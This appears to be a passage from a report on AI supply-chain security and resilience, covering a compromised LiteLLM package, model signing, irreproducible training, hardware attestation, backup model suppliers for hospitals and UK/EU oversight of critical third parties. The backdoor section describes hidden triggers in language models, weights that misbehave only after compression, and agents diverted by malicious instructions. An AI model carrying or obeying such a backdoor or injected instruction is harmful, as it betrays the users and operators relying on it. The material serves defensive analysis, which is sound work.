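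Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public code would also have exposed the malware. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found an extra line in a settings file that copied a folder of malware into the finished package. Neither the line nor the folder was in any public version of the code. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how developers noticed a similar mismatch during an earlier attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition package. But four other files in the malicious LiteLLM release also differed from the public code, and legitimate releases contained the same four edits, so an automatic comparison can't reject every difference.

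LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells customers to trust the old key only on images published before the attack, so they have to check the date as well as the signature. Since 15 November, each release has received a short-lived certificate instead, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no long-lasting key to steal and makes unauthorised signatures easier to find. However, the certificate identifies the release program in LiteLLM's own repository as the signer. The October attacker altered that program, so the same attack would probably still produce a valid signature.

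### Why nobody can repeat a training run exactly

An outsider can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the supplier's source code. If the same source code and tools always produce the same file, a different hash reveals tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 per cent of packages in one version of Debian, a widely used operating system, can be reproduced this way.

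Training a model usually gives a different result each time, partly because of rounding. If a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Accelerators split each sum among many small processors, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences grow over millions of steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and a different chip or driver can still change the result.

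If an attacker takes over a developer's training computers and plants a backdoor, the finished model can still have a valid signature and attestation. Repeating the training honestly would give different weights anyway, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the verifiability gap, one of four gaps they identify in AI supply chains. Their most practical suggestion is to have outsiders repeat individual steps, such as preparing data and compressing the model, and compare the hashes. They would then have to trust the developer only for the training itself.

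Liu and Tsai tested how well this works for compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. They examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026, leaving out two that contained no model. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The GGUF format has no place to record the software environment, and only 19 of the model pages named the version of the compression program.

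Despite this result, it may still be possible to rebuild some of these files, since the original weights and other necessary data seemed to be available for up to 148 of the 198. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, the information on the model pages was enough to reproduce one file exactly. The researchers then supplied two missing details: the number format of each part of the model, and whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight files on one common type of processor and five on another.

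Making the processor round twice removed nearly all the differences between the two types. In one test, the compressed model's prediction error rose by 0.06 per cent, which could be due to chance. Publishers could therefore make many of their files checkable with little loss of accuracy, although all eight files came from one publisher that discloses more than most.

A developer's signature on a model's original weights doesn't protect a hospital that runs someone else's compressed copy, unless that copy can be rebuilt exactly from the signed weights. Even an exact rebuild shows only that whoever compressed the model did so honestly. The rebuild would also reproduce any backdoor in the original, and an attacker can design weights that behave normally until someone compresses them.

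### Versions, silent changes and missing ancestors

The other three gaps that Cesarano and Monperrus describe affect whole products as well as single files. One of them, the versioning gap, means a company can't reliably return to a combination of parts that worked. A lock file can restore last month's software packages, but no standard file also restores the model, the search index and the instructions that the company tested with them. If the company used the model through an API and the provider has retired it, the company can't restore that combination at all.

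The observability gap makes it hard to tell which part caused a problem. Suppose an assistant that searches a company's documents starts giving worse answers over a two-week period. In that time, staff also rebuilt the search index, tightened a content filter and edited the assistant's instructions. Response times and error counts look normal. If the system had stored the version of every part alongside each answer, staff could compare answers from before and after each change. Cesarano and Monperrus write that mainstream systems for running models don't store this information.

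Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything that others built from it. Without it, investigators could not list the image generators affected by the illegal material in LAION-5B. Tracing is harder for models than for most software because developers can merge several models into one. If someone merges four models, each itself a merger of four others, the result has 20 ancestors. Even if each ancestor has a 95 per cent chance of complete records, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

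Suppliers also have reasons to keep these records private, since a list of training data can reveal trade secrets or invite a lawsuit. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that disclose as little as possible, such as one confirming that a model was not trained on a particular dataset, but they expect that regulators or customers will have to demand them.

### Who signs, and who checks

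Free tools for signing models are now available. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version of one in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The tool hashes each file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so customers have to check only the files they use. Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, as it explains in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle, another model repository, has also adopted the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). These announcements don't show how many customers check the signatures.

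Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that people rarely sign their work unless a system does it for them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on only 9.65 per cent of 399,520 code changes that people uploaded themselves. The share was 33 per cent when it included changes by bots and those made on GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically.

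Model size is another obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte, and that every change requires a new hash and signature. A program that hashes a gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes to process a terabyte. The paper proposes using GPUs and arranging the hashes in a tree. The program hashes small blocks of the file, then pairs of those hashes, and so on up to a single hash at the top. If one block out of a million changes, the program recalculates only about 20 hashes above that block. The tree saves little work after fine-tuning that changes every weight.

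Bills of materials are at an earlier stage. Of the two main formats for software, CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and SPDX did so in 2024, but good figures on how many suppliers fill them in are hard to find. Cesarano and Monperrus write that these documents describe single components without connecting them, so a customer may learn the name of a base model but not what went into it.

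### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which keeps the program's data encrypted in memory. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program. A customer can check this statement before sending confidential data or the key to a model's weights. The cloud provider's staff shouldn't be able to read either.

Nvidia introduced this protection for AI accelerators with the H100. In a 2024 benchmark, the protection slowed typical requests to language models by less than 7 per cent. Cesarano and Monperrus call hardware attestation promising but say it doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

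The protection also has physical weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to observe data travelling between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems and could forge the signed statements. The attack requires access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not a dishonest data-centre employee, one of the people the technology is supposed to guard against. Even a genuine statement shows only which program is running, so the hardware would also protect a poisoned model loaded by that program.

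### Searching the weights for backdoors

A scanner has to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams had to recover triggers hidden in language models, and the organisers told them what the triggers made the models write. The best teams scored about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers, roughly the same as random guessing from similar text. They were much better at finding other text that produced the same output. Finding such text therefore doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor.

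A backdoor is easier to detect while it is active. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect when its deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the test rated the one with the trigger as more suspicious over 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers had built these backdoors themselves, and an attacker's might look different inside the model. The test also works only once the trigger has appeared, so it can't show that a model is safe before use.

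Liu and Tsai tried to detect tampering by comparing a compressed model with honest rebuilds. Their statistics could miss random changes in as much as about 0.2 per cent of the weights (about 3 million in their test model of 1.5 billion), because honest rebuilds on different computers also vary. A change aimed at one part of the model went undetected, so they recommend exact rebuilding instead.

Developers who find a problem may not know how to fix it. Nguyen, Le and Babar collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and studied 753 of them closely. Software problems often had a concrete solution, such as installing a different version, but problems with models and data often did not.

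### When the model stays with the provider

A customer that uses a model through an API has no model file to hash, rebuild or scan. The customer can still test the model's answers and check the software that connects to the provider.

| What the customer wants to know | Can it find out alone? |
|---|---|
| Whether the connecting software is the official version | Yes, from hashes and signatures |
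| Whether answers have become worse | Yes, with regular tests |
| Whether an advertised open-weight model is the one answering | Partly, by comparing answers with its own copy |
| Exactly which weights produced an answer | No, it needs a signed record or hardware attestation |
| What data the developer used, and who could alter the weights | No, it needs disclosure or an outside audit |
| Whether the model has a backdoor | No, and the provider may not know either |

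Regular tests need enough questions to reveal a real fall in accuracy. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions will typically vary by √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, by chance, so a fall to 85 per cent would be easy to miss. With 1,000 questions, the typical variation is about 1 point, and the same fall would be clear.

Comparing a service's answers with those of a known copy of the model can reveal substitutions. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models through an API. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Some providers may have compressed the models to save money, but their customers weren't getting exactly what Meta had published. This test is impossible for a model whose weights are secret, unless the provider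 lets an independent auditor run it.

Providers could offer stronger evidence of what they are running. Apple, for example, publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. An AI provider could sign each answer together with a hash of the weights that produced it. A hospital could then see when the model changed and run its tests again, though the hash wouldn't show whether the model was safe.

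## Second suppliers and rules for critical ones

When a hospital's model gets worse or becomes unavailable, the hospital needs another model to send its requests to. A contract with a second developer provides access to one, but making it a working replacement takes much more preparation.

### What a hospital has to duplicate

Take a hospital that uses one developer's model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients who are going home. Its staff have fitted most parts of the system to that model, and each part needs work before another model can take over:

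| Part | What the second model needs |
|---|---|
| Instructions | New wording, because staff adjusted the old wording to the first model's habits |
| Tests | The same cases, but a fresh round of marking |
| Access to patient records | Its own permissions, security review and data-protection agreement |
| Checks on the letters | Changes to suit a different layout and different typical mistakes |
| Capacity | An agreed limit high enough for all the hospital's letters |
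| Staff knowledge | People who know how this model fails and whom to call |

Testing is likely to be the largest continuing cost. If clinicians mark 1,000 letters at three minutes each, one round takes 50 hours. If each developer replaces its model four times a year, marking takes 200 hours a year with one developer and 400 with two. Another model could do some of the marking, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it marks.

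A second supplier may lack capacity when it is needed, because many of a large provider's customers turn to the same few alternatives on the day it fails. By Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT has more users than Gemini and Claude combined, so if even half of ChatGPT's users moved, the other two would face far more demand than usual. When ChatGPT failed on 4 June 2024, Claude and Perplexity also had problems, and TechCrunch speculated that displaced users might have overloaded them. A hospital would be wise to get its second provider's capacity limit in writing.

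The two models may also share a cloud, a network provider or a login system, which limits how much a second contract can help. The hospital may add another shared part itself if it puts a layer of software between its application and the models. Shelby recommends such a layer so that a firm can replace the provider without rewriting the application. But in 2026, malicious releases of one such layer, LiteLLM, put the keys to every connected provider at risk at once. A hospital that uses a layer like this could keep a simple direct connection to its second provider and store that key elsewhere.

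### Practising the switch

Suppose the first provider has five outages a year, each lasting four hours. Without a backup, the hospital loses 20 hours. With a second provider, and a switch that takes an hour and always works, it loses five. But if nobody has tried the switch since the second model last changed, it might work only 60 per cent of the time. The expected loss is then

5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4) = 11 hours

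If practice raises the success rate to 95 per cent, the loss falls to 5.75 hours. The hospital nearly halves its lost time without either provider becoming more reliable.

Hospitals have little room for this kind of practice. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and limited testing windows among the conditions that much AI security research ignores. A hospital can work up to a full switch in stages. First, the second model writes letters from old notes, and these go only to the staff who compare them with the originals. After that, the hospital can permanently send the second model 5 per cent of its real work. This shows that the permissions and the contract still work, and it gives staff some experience of the model. It is a slow way to find subtle faults, though, because at a hospital that produces 200 letters a day, the second model would write ten a day and take 100 days to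 write 1,000.

The hospital can then switch everything to the second model for an hour on a quiet afternoon, and later repeat the exercise without warning most of the staff. It also needs to practise switching back and working without either model.

Shelby sorts AI dependencies by what happens in that last case. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model with acceptable effort. It is "degradable" if the firm could fall back on something simpler, such as staff or fixed rules, and still provide tolerable service. It is "irreducible" if losing the AI means losing the service.

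A dependency can move from one class to another without anyone deciding to move it, if its fallback is neglected. Shelby's principle is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". In one of Shelby's examples, an AI assistant answers a bank's customers, and a staffed contact centre can take over if it fails. If the assistant works well, the bank will be tempted to cut staff until too few remain to take the calls. In another, a bank replaces its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then retires the rules. Unless somebody maintains the rules, the bank can't return to them if the model fails.

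Shelby would also have firms decide in advance how wrong a model can be before they treat it as failed. The hospital might set limits of two hours without service and one letter in 200 with a wrong dose. It can measure the error rate only if someone keeps checking letters.

Manual fallbacks can run short when several organisations need them at the same time. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves several London hospitals. The hospitals couldn't match patients' blood at the usual speed, so they relied more on type O, which is safe for most people. This fallback worked, but it drew on a stock that the whole country shared, and the national blood service had to appeal for donors.

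### How often firms switch

Companies seem to rarely change AI suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that 11 per cent of the companies it surveyed had switched model providers in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. In cloud computing, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch each year. It blamed technical differences between clouds and the fees for moving data out.

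These figures don't directly measure how hard it is to switch, since satisfied customers have no reason to leave. A 2025 survey of 100 technology chiefs by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gives more direct evidence. It found that companies became more reluctant to change models after building agents that carry out many steps, because they had spent so long adjusting the instructions and safeguards for each step. In the same survey, 37 per cent of companies used five or more models, but these aren't necessarily backups for one another, because companies often choose different models for different jobs. If one model writes code and another answers customers, the company depends on both.

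It is much less clear how many firms have practised working without their AI supplier. Shelby suspects that many have never included AI in their continuity plans, because one department usually looks after AI and another handles outages, but offers no count. The closest evidence concerns ordinary computer systems. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack on their main databases, and required 28 of them to carry out a recovery. It found that the banks had plans but needed to improve them. Banks have practised database recovery for decades, so their plans for losing an AI model are probably less mature.

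### An open-weight model in reserve

A hospital could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers. It would then not depend on a provider's cloud or network to run the model, and nobody could withdraw it. Hugging Face turned to such a model after its July intrusion, and points out that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months since 2023. A reserve only has to do the job the hospital's current model does, so it doesn't need to match the newest model. If the hospital built its letter-writing system around a model that is now a year old, an open-weight model six months behind the leaders could be just as good. General test scores can't show this, partly because developers may tune their models to well-known tests, so the hospital would still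 have to mark its own 1,000 letters. The lag matters more for work that only the newest models can do, or that needs a restricted model such as Mythos.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most organisations. The memory that a model's weights take up is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

DeepSeek's R1, a large open-weight model from 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators costs several hundred thousand dollars and has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights and users' conversations. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each halves the memory they need but may make the answers slightly worse.

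One reader commented under Hugging Face's account that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2, the model the company had used. Four Sparks have 512 gigabytes of memory between them, so they could plausibly run a compressed copy. But a Spark reads its memory at about an eighteenth of the speed of an H200. That might be fast enough for one person investigating an attack, but hundreds of doctors would wait a long time for their letters.

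Ten hospitals could share one server to cut the cost. This works if they need it on different days. If all ten use the same commercial provider, they will all need the server when that provider fails, so it has to be large enough for all ten at once.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A hospital that has downloaded one can keep running it even if relations with China break down. But the hospital still depends on the developer for better versions, and the developer can keep its next model private. Governments may also restrict what organisations can use. The United States put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The listing limits what American companies can sell to Zhipu. It doesn't forbid anyone to download Zhipu's models, but it could deter a cautious buyer.

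The models can have weaknesses of their own. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The center has an interest in promoting American AI, and newer models may do better. Two months later CrowdStrike reported that about 19 per cent of the code written by DeepSeek's R1 model had serious flaws, rising to 27 per cent when the request said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, not a deliberate backdoor. A hospital that tested R1 only with ordinary requests would have missed the increase.

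Open-weight models from elsewhere reduce this dependence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, fits on one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. It is much smaller than the leading Chinese models, but it might be good enough for letters. A hospital with modest needs may have more choice than a company that wants the strongest backup.

### Public computers with foreign chips

Some governments have built computers that could hold such a reserve. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. Both computers are small by the industry's standards. If each chip counts as one H100, Isambard-AI has about 0.4 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and JUPITER about 1.6 per cent.

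Even so, Isambard-AI could serve many people in an emergency. If each group of eight chips runs one copy of a large open-weight model and produces 3,000 tokens a second, the whole machine could produce about two million tokens a second. That is enough for 68,000 people at once, at 30 tokens a second each. But scientists use these machines for research, and their projects can wait in a queue. For a hospital service, someone would have to arrange in advance staff on call at night, a secure connection to patient records, and an agreement about whose work stops when the emergency begins.

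A public computer protects a country against a foreign provider that closes accounts or obeys its own government's ban. It does much less to reduce dependence on chip suppliers. Both machines use main chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and basic software from Nvidia. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including allies such as Poland and Switzerland, could import. The next administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. Chips already in Bristol would have kept working under such a rule, so a domestic machine gives a country several years to find another supplier. Few other suppliers could fill a large order, and Huawei has too few chips to sell abroad.

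### How regulators treat suppliers that many banks share

A bank can rehearse switching to another provider, but it can't see how many other banks plan to switch to the same one. Financial regulators can ask all of them. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three model suppliers that firms named most often made up 44 per cent of all those named, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

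Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, lists four concerns of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system: banks and insurers may rely on AI for their main financial decisions, traders may use it in ways that destabilise markets, AI suppliers may fail, and attackers may become more capable. In April 2026 the committee thought that firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the whole system. It expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

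Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted faster action. In January it called British financial firms "overly reliant" on a few American technology companies, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). It told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, and wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Breeden denied that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, and said it was working AI into its cyber and operational tests. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", Computer Weekly reported.

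A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury decides which suppliers qualify, usually on the regulators' advice, as the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains. The European Union has a similar scheme under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) describes.

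| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | Three EU financial authorities |
| What they consider | Danger to financial stability or confidence | Systemic importance, role in essential activities, available alternatives |
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Suppliers designated | 9 | 19 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
| Main powers | Making and enforcing rules, gathering information | Inspections, recommendations, some fines |

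Britain first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three companies that provide payment or other financial technology (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The EU's list includes the three largest cloud providers as well as IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026).

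British regulators can require designated suppliers to report incidents in stages, assess their own weaknesses, accept reviews by outside experts and test whether their services could keep running through a severe disruption or recover from it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation, and that banks still have to manage their own suppliers and make contingency plans.

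No specialist AI developer was on either list in early December 2026, so the Treasury had met only part of the parliamentary committee's request, with less than a month to go. Business Quarter reports that European officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December that such companies would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but set no date.

The cloud designations may cover some AI models indirectly. A bank buys Claude from a designated supplier if it uses Amazon Bedrock, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic. But British oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, and Bedrock may not be one of them. Even if it is, regulators would check whether the service recovers from an outage, so a model that responds quickly but gives wrong answers could still pass.

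DORA's inspectors can recommend changes, and a supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide sales for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with annual sales of $100 billion could pay about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million in total. That is enough to make most companies respond to the inspectors, but it doesn't give the EU control of a data centre in Virginia. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, note that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though DORA's list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

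Regulators will at least learn more about which suppliers financial firms rely on. From 2027 British firms will have to report more about these suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The European Central Bank is encouraging financial firms to map their own AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. With this information, a regulator could notice if, for example, 30 banks had all named the same backup.

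### More suppliers, or better-guarded ones

One argument for having few suppliers is that inspectors can examine each one more closely. A team of 30 specialists could spend months with each of three model developers, but would mostly have to rely on written forms if it had 60 to cover. A fix at one of the three would also protect a large share of users at once.

Having more suppliers of powerful models creates a further problem, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one that will give it. If three developers each refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a fourth refuses 60 per cent, criminals will learn to use the fourth. Each additional company that holds such a model's weights also gives thieves another target.

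People who want more suppliers point to outages, prices and suppliers' power to refuse service. A bank with a workable alternative can bargain with its provider and keep operating if a government bans that provider. These arguments don't necessarily conflict with concerns about misuse. If banks that all use one developer spread their work evenly over three existing ones, the largest single failure affects a third as many banks, and nobody new acquires a dangerous model. Publishing the weights of the most capable model would also give banks another option, but criminals could use it too. Since many banking and hospital tasks don't need the most capable model, governments can encourage alternatives for everyday work and still be strict about the few models that could do the most damage.

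Regulation could strengthen the largest suppliers. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their oversight costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The largest suppliers can easily afford these charges, and small companies don't face them unless the Treasury designates them, so the greater danger is probably that designation improves a supplier's reputation. A bank's purchasing department may see the designated supplier as the safe choice, even though British rules forbid suppliers to present designation as an endorsement. DORA's joint oversight director says AI companies have expressed interest in joining that scheme, so some may expect it to help their business.

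That justifies watching which suppliers gain customers after designation, but it is a weak reason to leave critical suppliers unregulated. Banks already depend on them, and a bank's staff can't inspect Amazon's recovery plans as a regulator can.

Neither scheme does much about suppliers further upstream. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that designated companies in Britain have to manage risks in their own supply chains. Regulators can therefore ask a cloud provider what it would do without new accelerators, but they can't make TSMC build another factory. Some shared parts are easier to duplicate. Form3, one of the payment companies on the British list, runs its services on several clouds at once, according to Wraight. A bank that uses Form3 gets some protection against a cloud failure without building its own multi-cloud system, although it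 then depends on Form3.
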